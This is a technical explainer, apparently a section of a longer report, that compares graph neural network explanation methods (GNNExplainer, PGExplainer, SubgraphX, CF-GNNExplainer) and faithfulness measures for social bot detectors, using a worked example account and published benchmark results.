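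$$e_{jk} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{jk}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. At a very low temperature, the link stays with probability $e^{\omega}/(1+e^{\omega})$, which is 0.88 for a score of 2. The method runs the detector on the weighted graph and trains the small network to keep the output close to the original, with size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer. It trains on many accounts at once, so to explain a new account it only has to compute the scores and list the highest.

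PGExplainer learns from many accounts, so its output depends on more than A's data. But if B and C have the same vector, PGExplainer must give their links the same score, whereas GNNExplainer can arbitrarily select one over the other.

Luo and colleagues' loss compares the new probabilities with the original ones, rather than maximising the probability of the label. If every link must be either in or out, this changes the best explanation for A. Keeping B, C and E reproduces the original 0.82 exactly, while dropping E gives 0.88 and a slightly higher loss (0.492 against 0.475). With a very small size penalty, the method could keep E. But its output has no plus or minus signs, so a reader would see E listed as a reason for "bot", although E lowers the score.

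PGExplainer explains only links. Luo and colleagues left out features because methods for ordinary neural networks already cover them. Another weakness is that all accounts share one network. If that network was trained mostly on accounts labelled as bots because of their bot-like followers, it may favour the same pattern in an account that the detector flagged for its profile. It will still rank that account's links and return the top five if asked, even if every link lowered the bot score.

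Its main advantage is speed. Yuan and colleagues timed three of the methods on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms each, using one graphics processor. The same speeds give a rough idea of what explaining every labelled bot in TwiBot-22 would cost:

| Method | Time per molecule | Time for 139,943 accounts at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training | 53 minutes |
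| GNNExplainer | 16.2 seconds | 26 days |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 seconds | 126 days |

Explaining an account with more than 25 accounts in its neighbourhood would take longer. The speed ranking does not measure the quality of the explanations. In the same test, removing SubgraphX's explanation lowered the score by 0.55 on average, against 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer.

### SubgraphX and Shapley values for links

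The two masking methods score links separately and then assemble a subgraph from the highest scores, so its parts may not be connected. SubgraphX searches for a connected subgraph directly. It begins with the whole neighbourhood and removes one account at a time until the subgraph is below a size limit. Since it cannot try every sequence of removals, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more of its effort on sequences that have gone well so far. At each step it picks the removal a with the highest value of

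$$Q(a) + \lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(a_k)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

R(a) is the importance of the subgraph that the removal would leave, Q(a) is the average importance of the final subgraphs that the search has reached through that removal, and C(a) is the number of times the search has chosen that removal. The second term favours removals that the search has rarely tried. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 searches per explanation.

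The importance of a subgraph is its Shapley value, computed with the same formula that SHAP uses for features. The subgraph counts as one player, and each nearby account outside it as another. To reduce computation, the method ignores accounts too far away for the detector to pass messages between them and the subgraph, and it averages over 100 random sets of the remaining accounts.

With zeroing, as in SubgraphX, the pair B and C adds 2 to A's score z, more than any other pair. If the size limit allows A and two neighbours, the method returns B and C. If it allows a third neighbour, the method adds D, which contributes nothing, rather than E, which would lower the total to 1.5. A size limit that is too large can therefore lead to explanations that include accounts with no effect on the score.

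Shapley values can also divide the score among single links, which gives a signed number for each neighbour. Only A's direct links matter here because the detector has one round. Taking z to be 0 when A has no neighbours, the values are:

| Neighbour | Shapley contribution to z, deletion | Shapley contribution to z, zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| B | +1.90 | +1.00 |
| C | +1.90 | +1.00 |
| D | −0.54 | 0 |
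| E | −1.76 | −0.50 |

Both columns add up to A's score of 1.5. Under zeroing, B adds 1 no matter when it joins. Under deletion, its effect depends on which neighbours have already joined. B adds 4 if it joins first, because it then supplies the whole average, but only 0.83 if it joins last. Its average effect across all orders is 1.90.

In a detector with two rounds, removing a neighbour and removing a link would have different effects. If B also followed C, B's features could still reach A through C after the link from B to A was deleted, so the deletion would measure only part of B's influence.

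Yuan and colleagues' version without sampling took more than ten hours on the same molecules. Sampling is much faster, but the explanations can differ from run to run.

### CF-GNNExplainer

The other three methods look for links that are enough to support a label. CF-GNNExplainer looks for links that the label cannot do without. Lucic and colleagues define a matrix P with a 1 for every link to keep and a 0 for every link to delete, and minimise

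$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$$

The first part lowers the probability of the original label until the label changes, then becomes zero. The second part is the number of deleted links, weighted by β. The method stores a number for each link, converts it to 0 or 1, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to adjust the stored numbers. In the experiments, it ran for 500 rounds and returned the smallest set of deletions that had changed the label. Unlike the masking methods, it does not require choosing the size of the explanation in advance.

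No single deletion flips A's label, because even the largest drop leaves the bot probability at 0.66. Deleting both B and C lowers it to 0.27 and flips the label to "human". No other pair does this, so the counterfactual explanation is that the detector would have labelled A human if neither B nor C had followed it.

The smallest explanation depends on the threshold, which varied from 0.18 to 0.70 in Qian and colleagues' experiments. At 0.70, deleting either B or C alone flips A's label, so there are two equally small explanations. At 0.18, deleting both does not flip the label, and the smallest set that does is B, C and D. Deleting all three leaves only E and lowers the probability to 0.12. D is a neutral account, but it is part of this explanation because A's neighbourhood looks entirely human only once D is gone too. Zeroing cannot flip the label at this threshold because it cannot lower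 the probability below 0.38.

Lucic and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer on three artificial graphs whose labels depend on small planted patterns. It deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 links on average, and at least 94% of its explanations deleted only links inside the planted pattern. However, it found no deletions that changed the label for 21%, 7% and 39% of the nodes in the three graphs. Such deletions existed, because deleting links at random changed the label of every node. But the random deletions were too large to be useful explanations. They removed about 503 links per node in the densest graph, where CF-GNNExplainer also failed most often.

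A failure on real accounts could therefore mean that the search missed a solution, or that the account's own features are enough to produce the label regardless of its links. Because the method only deletes links, it also cannot find cases where one more human follower would have changed the result. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes a related method, RCExplainer, as more robust to noise in the input.

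### One-sided explanations

GNNExplainer and SubgraphX leave E out of their explanations because E lowers the probability of "bot". CF-GNNExplainer leaves it out because deleting it would make A look even more like a bot. A moderator who sees only B and C would not learn that A follows E, an account that looks human and reduced the bot probability from 0.88 to 0.82.

This happens because the methods search for the best support for "bot", which leads them to remove contrary evidence. The case against an account then looks stronger than it was, and the effect grows with the amount of evidence in the account's favour. If A followed two more accounts like E, its mean signal would be 0.17 and its bot probability 0.58, barely above the threshold, but GNNExplainer would still return B and C. If A followed four more, the mean would be −0.125 and the detector would label it human.

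The omissions in an explanatory subgraph matter most to people wrongly flagged as bots. If the false label comes from a person's links to bots, which Zhang and colleagues treat as noise, the subgraph should usefully identify those bots. But it would leave out the person's links to other humans, which might suggest that the label is wrong.

Two remedies take fairly little computation. One is to run GNNExplainer again for the other label, which Ying and colleagues' objective allows. If it explained the label "human" for A, it would keep E and drop B and C. The other is to report signed contributions for all the neighbours. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) notes that whether link scores can be negative depends on the explanation method. Even with a method that allows negative scores, showing only the highest scores would hide E again.

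### The direction and type of a link

B and C follow A, while A chose to follow D and E. An explanation that treats these links alike would hide that difference. The input to some GNNs already hides it, because common types such as graph convolutional networks need links that run both ways, so their users often add a reverse link for every one-way link.

In *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Sun, Li and Dong (2025) studied how making links two-way affects explanations. The two-way version of a graph can be built from the original, so it cannot contain more information about the detector's output than the original does. They joined artificial graphs with one-way or two-way links, trained a GNN on each version, and checked how well an explainer ranked the planted pattern's links above the others. On one of these graphs, GNNExplainer's AUC was 0.793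 with two-way links and 0.914 when the input kept direction. PGExplainer's rose from 0.778 to 0.905. On graphs where direction did not matter, the two inputs gave similar results.

The experiment trained a different GNN for each kind of input, so some of the gain may come from a better GNN rather than a better explanation of the same one. It also included no follow graph. If a detector is built on a two-way graph, explanations of its decisions cannot depend on who followed whom. BotRGCN avoids this problem by using separate link types.

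The reverse error is also possible. The detector takes a single average over all four of A's neighbours, so an explanation drawn with an arrow from B to A would wrongly suggest that the direction of the follow mattered.

Separate link types change the explanation even when the score stays the same. Suppose that A's detector instead added the mean signal of A's followers to the mean signal of the accounts A follows, each with a weight of 1. The two means are 2 and −0.5, so z is 1.5 as before, and A's bot probability is still 0.82. But the effects of deletion are different:

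| Link deleted | Bot probability, one average | Bot probability, separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| B follows A | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| A follows D | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| A follows E | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With separate averages, deleting B has no effect, because C alone keeps the followers' average at 2. Deleting D now lowers A's bot probability, because D had been diluting the human-like signal from E, the only other account that A follows. D is neutral, yet it counts towards "human" in one detector and towards "bot" in the other, although both give A the same score. Its Shapley value under deletion changes from −0.54 to +0.25. Explaining why a neighbour counted for or against an account therefore requires knowing how the detector groups its links.

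Ying and colleagues allow for several link types by using a separate mask for each, and PyG's explainers also handle graphs with several types of node and link. PGExplainer's formula does not include the link type. If accounts A and B follow each other, BotRGCN sends two messages from B to A, one for each link type, with different weights. PGExplainer's formula uses the same three vectors for both messages, so it gives them the same score. To explain such a detector, PGExplainer would need to take the link type as an input too.

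Size penalties also cause a problem when an account has many more links of one type than another. If an account has 1,000 followers and follows 5 others, each followed account makes up a much larger share of the average for its link type than each follower does. A mask with the same penalty for every link will tend to keep the followed accounts, even if the followers as a group contributed more to the score.

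### Accounts with thousands of followers

Suppose a larger version of A has 2,000 neighbours like B and C, 1,000 like D and 1,000 like E. The mean signal is still 0.75, so the score is the same. Deleting one of the bot-like neighbours lowers the probability by about 0.0001, and flipping the label would take 1,500 such deletions.

No short list of neighbours explains this label. If GNNExplainer kept the links to ten bot-like accounts and set the rest to zero, the detector would output a probability of 0.50, well below the original 0.82. If it deleted the rest, the average over those ten would be 2 and the probability would rise to 0.98. Any other ten of the 2,000 would give the same results. Showing ten accounts would suggest that they were important, though each had almost no influence.

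A single search with SubgraphX would also take nearly ten million runs of the detector at the settings Yuan and colleagues used. The search would have to remove 3,990 neighbours one at a time. At each step, they considered 12 candidates and ran the detector on 100 pairs of inputs for each. They chose the candidates by number of links, so the most bot-like followers might rarely be among them.

A more useful explanation would describe groups, for example that half of the account's neighbours look like bots. For the larger A, that group contributes 2 to the score and the human-like accounts contribute −0.5. Scoring a group also captures effects that its members have only together. In the small version of A, deleting B or C lowers the probability by 0.16 each, but deleting both lowers it by 0.55. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) make this argument for links in general in *Towards Faithful Graph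 Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. Their method divides a graph into clusters around well-connected nodes and tests each cluster as a whole. They tested it only on labels for entire graphs. Its clusters also depend on how the nodes are connected, and A's neighbours are all linked to A and not to each other, so the structure would not separate B and C from D and E. Grouping by features or by each neighbour's own bot score would suit follow graphs better.

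In *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025) sorted small patterns of links by the labels of the accounts in them, and calculated how much each kind of pair of accounts adds to the likelihood that an account is a bot. Their detector is not a GNN, so this does not explain a GNN's label, but reasons in this form remain readable when an account has thousands of neighbours.

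### Accounts with few or no links

Some accounts, including many in the sparse TwiBot-20 graph, have so few links that there is little to choose between when tracing a label. *LGB* (2024) reports that graph neural networks perform worse on isolated and sparsely linked accounts, so it is especially useful to double-check the labels of these accounts.

If an account with A's profile had B as its only neighbour, its bot probability would be 0.98. Deleting B would leave no neighbours to average. Software usually substitutes zero for the missing average, which would give a probability of 0.50 here, but a detector could learn a special value for this case and give a different probability. The measured importance of B therefore depends partly on the value the detector uses for accounts with no neighbours.

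PGExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer consider only links, so they return nothing for an account that has none. The explanation then has to come from the account's features. But having no followers may itself have raised the score, as a low follower count did in Yang and colleagues' detector, and none of the four methods can point to a missing link. They can miss the same kind of reason for a better-connected account, such as the fact that no established account follows it.

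### Which methods have run on bot data

The papers that introduced the four methods did not use social bot data. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs, molecules and Reddit threads. On the artificial graphs, it was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives at finding planted patterns. The Reddit threads are the closest to social media, but the GNN classified them as question-and-answer threads or discussions and did not classify accounts. Luo and colleagues used artificial graphs and molecules. Yuan and colleagues used both, along with sentences represented as graphs of words, and Lucic and colleagues used only artificial graphs.

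*XG-BoT* (2022) applied GNNExplainer to a detector for botnets, which are networks of infected computers, and found that it highlighted relevant neighbours when the detector was right. The nodes in that graph are computers rather than social media accounts, and the links are network traffic. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists another botnet application and work on detecting people who spread fake news on social networks. Both people and bots spread fake news, so that work does not establish how well explainers perform on bot labels. Some recent bot detectors do produce explanatory subgraphs for accounts in the TwiBot datasets, but they use their own explanation modules.

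Tests on bot data would also need a different measure of success. In the artificial graphs, the researchers planted the pattern that determines each label, so they could check whether an explainer found it. Lucic and colleagues point out that no real dataset for classifying nodes came with known correct explanations. TwiBot labels only whether an account is a bot, not which of its followers are evidence for that label.

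## Testing whether an explanation matches the detector

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector computed, and plausible if it convinces the reader. It can have one property without the other. A moderator might accept that A was labeled a bot because it adds follows quickly, a well-known sign of automation. But setting A's follow growth to zero lowers its bot probability only from 0.82 to 0.73, whereas deleting the follows from B and C lowers it to 0.27. An explanation that names B and C is therefore more faithful, though those names would mean nothing to most readers.

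*Zorro* (2021), which introduced a GNN explainer, calls the lack of known correct explanations a dilemma, since a trained model doesn't provide the reasons for its decisions. Most tests of faithfulness therefore change an account's input data and check whether the detector's score responds as the explanation implies.

### Fidelity and sparsity

Let G be the input that the detector uses to score an account, S the part of it that the explanation names, and G∖S the rest. With p for the probability of the label that the detector gave, the usual measures are

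$$\text{Fid}^+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = p(G) - p(S), \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

Fidelity-plus is the fall in the score after removing the explanation S. A high value means that S was necessary for the label. Fidelity-minus is the fall when only S remains. A value near or below zero means that S is sufficient to produce the label. Sparsity is the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. It matters because the full input is always a faithful explanation, according to *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods. Some papers instead report the share that the explainer selected, in which case lower is better.

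The table gives the three measures for A. It counts only A's four links and deletes links instead of zeroing them.

| Explanation | Bot probability without it | Fidelity-plus | Bot probability with only it | Fidelity-minus | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.98 | −0.16 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.98 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| B, C and D | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
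| E | 0.94 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

B and C together do well on both fidelity measures. B alone is sufficient to produce the label but not necessary, because the detector still assigns the label without it. The third row shows a weakness of fidelity-plus. D has a neutral signal, but adding it to the explanation raises fidelity-plus from 0.55 to 0.70, because deleting D as well leaves A with only its human-like neighbour.

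The numbers also depend on details that often differ between papers. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines both fidelity measures by the absolute change in probability, which discards the sign. E would then have a fidelity-plus of 0.12, not far from B's 0.16, although E is evidence that A is human. Fidelity-minus for B and C together would become 0.16, which is worse than the 0.06 for B, C and E. An explanation scores higher on the signed version if it supports the label, and higher on the absolute version if it reproduces the score.

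If the detector keeps all four links but zeroes the signals outside the explanation, B alone gives a bot probability of 0.73 instead of 0.98, and its fidelity-minus rises from −0.16 to 0.09. B still produces the label but no longer accounts for the whole score.

Removing a feature from the input requires choosing a replacement value, as it did for attributions. If the explanation is that A has no verified badge, replacing the badge value with zero changes nothing, so fidelity-plus is 0. Giving A a badge lowers its bot probability to 0.38, so fidelity-plus is 0.44. Using the badge value of a random account, when 40% of accounts are verified, gives an average fidelity-plus of 0.18.

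### Redundant neighbours

B fails the test of necessity because C can take its place. Such failures become more common as the number of similar neighbours grows, and bots run by one operator often look alike. Suppose that ten identical bots, each with a signal of 2, follow an account with A's profile, and that the account follows two others like E. The account's bot probability is 0.95. Deleting one of the ten bots lowers it by less than 0.01, so each bot seems irrelevant, although any one of them as the only neighbour would give a probability of 0.98.

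Deleting eight of the ten bots still leaves a probability of 0.73. Deleting the ninth lowers it to 0.50, which no longer exceeds the threshold, and deleting the tenth lowers it to 0.12. An explanation that correctly names eight of the ten bots therefore has a fidelity-plus of only 0.22. A low fidelity-plus can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but omits some interchangeable evidence. Fidelity-minus helps to distinguish these cases, because an explanation that named only the two human-like accounts would score badly on it.

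Reporting only fidelity-minus would also hide whether an explanation leaves out bots. B alone and B and C together both score −0.16, because the detector averages and one bot-like follower produces the same mean as two. An explainer that listed one bot out of ten would score very well on sufficiency and sparsity, but a moderator would not learn that the account had attracted a cluster.

### Inputs the detector never saw in training

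Removing links can produce a graph unlike any in the training data, so the score may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the removed links mattered. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) shows how serious this problem can be. It tests GNNs that classify whole graphs, using molecules, images of digits converted to graphs, and artificial graphs. For most of these datasets, the links that form the meaningful pattern were known, which allowed a comparison of three reference rankings of links: the correct one, a random one, and an inverted one that put the meaningful links last.

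A test that keeps only the top-ranked links should give the correct ranking the best score, but it often did not. On the digit images, the inverted ranking had by far the best faithfulness score. On one of the artificial datasets, the random ranking came first. In a set of molecules, the network classified the very fragments that made the molecules toxic as non-toxic.

One of several replies researchers have proposed is to remove less at a time. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the single large deletion with many random partial ones and averages the results, so most of the test graphs stay closer to the original. If each link the test may delete has a 50% chance of deletion, then for A, robust fidelity-minus is −0.04 when the explanation is B and −0.09 when it is the pair, while robust fidelity-plus is 0.08 and 0.22. Robust fidelity-minus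 therefore distinguishes the two explanations on sufficiency, which ordinary fidelity-minus did not.

*BAGEL* tests feature explanations with a measure called RDT-fidelity, which keeps the features in the explanation, fills in the others with many different values, and averages the results. This avoids relying on a single artificial value such as zero, but like SHAP, it can create impossible accounts.

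Amara and colleagues test an explainer by removing the 10% of links it ranks highest, continuing to train the GNN on the reduced graphs, and measuring its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They repeat this with larger shares, up to 90%. If accuracy falls, the removed links held information that the GNN could not get elsewhere. On an artificial dataset with planted patterns, an inverted ranking, which removed uninformative links first, lowered accuracy when the GNN was not retrained. With retraining, that drop disappeared, and the correct ranking caused a sharp fall once 10% of the links were gone.

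Five methods, including PGExplainer and integrated gradients, did no better than random removal on this test, while GNNExplainer did well. Random removal is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because removing even a few links of a planted pattern can destroy it. Redundant links also affect the result. Amara and colleagues warn that accuracy may not change when the most important links are removed, then fall suddenly once all the correlated ones are gone, as with the ten bots.

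Besides taking computing time, retraining produces a different network from the one whose decision needed explaining. If A's detector were retrained without any links from bot-like followers, it might rely on follow growth and give A the same label. B and C would then appear uninformative in the test, although the original detector used them.

The procedure would also need changes for bot detection, because each molecule is a separate graph while all the accounts share one. Deleting a follow that matters for one account's label may remove the only useful link for another's. Deleting every link that appears in any account's explanation could remove much of the network.

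It is unclear how far the original objection applies to follow graphs. Deleting most of a popular account's followers from the graph leaves a profile that still reports thousands of them, which looks like an impossible input. But the sparse TwiBot-20 graph already contains many such mismatches, so deletion may be a milder change for detectors trained on it than for those trained on a denser graph.

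### Planted patterns

Explanations still need to be tested against the detector on artificial graphs, where the planted pattern serves as the correct explanation, because a GNN may learn to predict the label from something else. Faber and colleagues (2021) made this point in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* and built three new test datasets, called infection, community and saturation. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) summarise how planted answers fail in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Several patterns may each be enough to predict the label, a weak GNN may have learned an unrelated rule, and some planted answers are so easy that choosing random nodes or links recovers them.

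A well-known test pattern is the "house", five nodes that form a triangle on top of a square. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) fed parts of the pattern to a GNN and found that the square or the triangle alone led to the right prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower for missing the rest, although the GNN rarely needs it. The paper proposes searching for the smallest pattern that gives the GNN a confident prediction and scoring explanations against that pattern instead. Because the result depends on the particular GNN, the search would have to be repeated for every newly trained network.

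Some evidence supports using planted patterns. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) used three datasets with known patterns to check scores for necessity and sufficiency, which count how often the label changes. The scores ranked explanation methods much as agreement with the known patterns did. The paper concludes that such scores can replace an answer key when none exists, which assumes that the answer keys it used were right. The retraining results in *GInX-Eval* partly support this assumption, because GNNs lost accuracy without the planted links and kept it without the others. However, the same results include the cases above in which faithfulness scores contradicted the key, so the agreement does not hold for every dataset or every way of removing links.

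A planted bot pattern would be a guess about how bots behave. Suppose a researcher creates artificial bots that all follow each other and also gives them newer accounts than the humans. A detector might learn to use only account age. An explainer that correctly reported age would then score zero, while one that highlighted the follows would get a perfect score even though the detector ignored them.

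### Measures that rank explanations differently

In the table for A, fidelity-plus ranks B, C and D above the pair B and C (0.70 against 0.55), while fidelity-minus ranks the pair first (−0.16 against −0.12). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they put two explanations in opposite orders for some input. They prove that every pair among three common criteria is rank-non-equivalent. Two of the three are the versions of fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus used for text. The third, infidelity, measures how well a set of attributions predicts the change in score when the input changes slightly.

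Azzolin and colleagues show that the existing measures of how well an explanation matches a GNN all follow one template. Each measure depends on two choices, how to change the input and how to measure the change in the output. Fidelity deletes either the explanation or everything outside it, and robust fidelity deletes random subsets. Another measure multiplies each element by its importance score and counts how often the label stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that an explanation with a high score under one choice can get the lowest possible score under another.

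They also measured the effect of the first choice. They had three GNNs classify artificial graphs and output an explanation with each prediction, then scored the sufficiency of those explanations in two ways. One method replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation with parts of other graphs and deleted random links from it. The other only deleted links. The top two networks scored 81 and 78 under the first method, but 82 and 84 under the second. The order of the top two also changed on graphs drawn from a different distribution. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often 2 to 9 points, so they are weaker evidence than the proof.

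Measures of necessity have a clearer fault. A's detector has one round of message passing, so a link between B and some other account cannot affect A. Adding two such links to the explanation "B and C" should make it worse, but fidelity-plus stays at 0.55 because removing irrelevant links does not change the detector's output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that robust fidelity-plus has the same blind spot. Their alternative deletes a fixed number of links from the explanation at random. For A, with one deletion, the average fall is 0.16 for the links of B and C, and 0.08 once the explanation includes the two irrelevant links. In their experiment, when explanations kept the top 90% of links instead of the top 30%, robust fidelity-plus rose only from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34.

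A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. An explanation is strictly sufficient only if no change to the rest of the input can alter the output. A's average includes the signals of all four neighbours, so only the full set of four is strictly sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for GNNs that give a different output for every different neighbourhood. A useful explanation of such a detector has to leave out something that affected the output, and a faithfulness score measures how large that effect was.

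No measure is correct for every purpose, so Shanklin and colleagues ask what could justify choosing one. They split a test into the altered inputs it compares, the response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the principal reasons. One US bank proposed choosing the reasons by their average Shapley-type contribution. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's form and purpose support some parts of that procedure but leave others open.

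By the same reasoning, different users of a bot detector would need different tests. An engineer who wants to know whether the detector relies on B's follow needs a test that deletes the link and recomputes the average. A moderator who wants to know whether the listed evidence is enough for the label needs fidelity-minus. In either case, a score means little unless its publisher states the settings. Azzolin and colleagues warn that an organisation could mislead people by choosing favourable settings and keeping them secret.

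### Comparisons of explainers

The best explainer differs between benchmarks, partly for these reasons. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight methods using a generator that creates graphs with planted patterns and adjustable properties. Their main artificial graph has 13,150 nodes with 11 features each. The explanations contained the top 25% of nodes, links or features. They measured accuracy by dividing the number of elements shared by the explanation and the planted pattern by the total number in either. They measured unfaithfulness by comparing the GNN's output on the full input with its output on the explanation. Unfaithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

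| Method | Accuracy, nodes | Unfaithfulness, nodes | Accuracy, links | Unfaithfulness, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.548 |

SubgraphX was the most accurate and most faithful method for nodes, and Agarwal and colleagues named it the best on average. For links, it was the most accurate but less faithful than a random choice. PGExplainer was the most faithful for links but less accurate than random. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the user wants to know which neighbours or which links mattered. For features, the test hardly separated any method from chance, and unfaithfulness was between 0.015 and 0.017 for all of them.

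Agarwal and colleagues also tested three sets of real molecules and concluded that explainers were more faithful on artificial graphs than on real ones. This is true of SubgraphX, whose unfaithfulness rose from 0.25 to between 0.47 and 0.61 on the molecules. The pattern is less clear across all eight methods, whose average unfaithfulness for nodes was 0.48 on the main artificial graph and 0.57, 0.40 and 0.36 on the molecules. SubgraphX was the most accurate method on one molecule set, with an accuracy of 0.371, but it was exactly as unfaithful there as a random choice.

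They found that explanations were about 56% more faithful when the planted evidence was homophilic than when it was heterophilic. If that carries over to social networks, explanations would be least reliable for bots that hide among humans.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark from July 2026. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. Their data were a citation network, a network of GitHub developers, film ratings and two artificial graphs. They tested the explainers without planted answers, by removing elements in the order an explainer gave and measuring pertinence, the share of steps at which the score had fallen further than under a random order. A pertinence of 0.5 corresponds to chance. They also counted the changes needed to alter the prediction, up to a limit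 of 100.

Gradient times input required the least computation of the methods applied to A, and it matched or beat the methods designed for graphs. On node classification, the task closest to bot detection, its pertinence was 0.94 for features and 0.86 for links. GNNExplainer scored 0.90 for features but only 0.54 for links, barely above chance. Gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds per explanation and GNNExplainer 0.87. Integrated gradients performed almost the same as gradient times input but took far longer on most tasks.

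This ranking covers only explainers that handle both nodes and links, support both classification and regression, score both features and links, and have an explicit open-source licence. These rules excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, GraphLIME, DEGREE and CLEAR. The benchmark also left counterfactual methods such as CF-GNNExplainer for later work. Of the four graph methods that can trace a bot label to neighbours, it therefore tested only GNNExplainer, a bias that Nerini and colleagues acknowledge.

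Pertinence also counts ties as failures. The best possible order for removing A's links starts with B and C and flips the label in two steps. A random order ties with it half the time at the first step and one time in six at the second, so the best order has a pertinence of only 0.67. The benchmark's guidelines describe values above 0.7 as strong alignment. Accounts with few links could therefore get mediocre scores even when their explanations are the best possible.

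The 2026 result seems to contradict *GInX-Eval*, which found gradient methods no better than chance. The difference probably comes from whether the network is retrained after links are removed. Amara and colleagues also scored the methods without retraining, and the gradient methods and single-link removal always beat GNNExplainer. The order reversed when they retrained on the same data. A gradient measures how sensitive the current network is to each link, which matters for explaining a decision it has already made. Retraining tests whether other information can replace what was removed. The 2026 test is therefore better suited to explaining a label an account has already received, but it deletes links without checking whether the detector can handle the resulting graphs.

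*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for explaining node classifications and found that none was best on every measure. So far the evidence supports testing several methods on the detector in use and choosing a more complex one only if it outperforms gradient times input, which takes little compute.

### Agreement with human experts

Asking experts which evidence matters tests an explanation's plausibility. The most detailed study of this kind on data resembling a moderation task comes from eBay. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a GNN that flags fraudulent transactions from a graph linking them to buyers, payment methods, email addresses and shipping addresses. Five experts rated the importance of each node from 0 to 2 in 41 neighbourhoods, 18 around a fraudulent transaction and 23 around a legitimate one, with an average of about 82 links each.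 The researchers scored each link by averaging the ratings of the two nodes it connects.

The experts agreed only moderately. Their average agreement score was 0.53, ranging from 0.31 to 0.77 between pairs, where random ratings gave about 0. The researchers then checked how many of an explainer's top five links were among the experts' top five:

| Ranking of links | Share of top five in common with experts |
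|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 |
| Random | 0.127 |

A link's edge betweenness is the number of shortest paths in the graph that pass through it. It depends only on the shape of the network, so it would be the same for any detector, even one that flagged transactions at random. GNNExplainer's agreement with the experts is therefore weak evidence that it found what the detector used. GNNExplainer and edge betweenness probably both favour central links, as the experts did.

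Rao and colleagues combined the betweenness and GNNExplainer rankings, fitting the weights on 21 neighbourhoods and testing them on the other 20. For the top five links, the best combination scored 0.456, against 0.455 for betweenness alone and 0.448 for GNNExplainer alone. The gain was larger for the top ten (0.811 against 0.782 and 0.776). But fitting an explainer to human ratings makes it more plausible by design, and could make it match the detector less closely whenever the detector's reasons differ from the experts'.

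Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 people for *GNNXEMPLAR* and found that they preferred written rules to pictures of subgraphs. This finding is useful for designing an interface, since a picture of the accounts within even two steps of a single account can include thousands, but a clear rule can still describe the detector incorrectly.

### Bot detectors

None of these comparisons included a social bot detector. The closest data were eBay transactions, used to measure agreement with experts, and the GitHub network, whose nodes are people, not bots. The other data were molecules, digit images, academic papers, film ratings and artificial graphs. These comparisons therefore don't establish whether SubgraphX, GNNExplainer or gradient times input gives the most faithful explanation of a label from BotRGCN.

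Nerini and colleagues expect running times to carry over to new data after adjusting for hardware and graph size. They advise measuring pertinence again on the data in use, especially the number of link removals needed to flip a label, because that number depends on how many neighbours a node has. In a follow graph, one flagged account may have two followers and another two million. The researchers recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for a first check and 200 or more before production use.

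Testing whether explanations match a bot detector would take little compute once the explanations exist. Fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus each need one extra run of the detector per account, which together comes to 23,652 runs for all the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20. Neither needs a correct explanation to compare with. The tester would have to decide whether to delete links or zero them, and report results separately for accounts with few and many neighbours. Bots whose neighbours are mostly human should also be reported separately, since results on the artificial graphs suggest that explanations are least faithful for them.

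## How much explanations change between runs and after small edits

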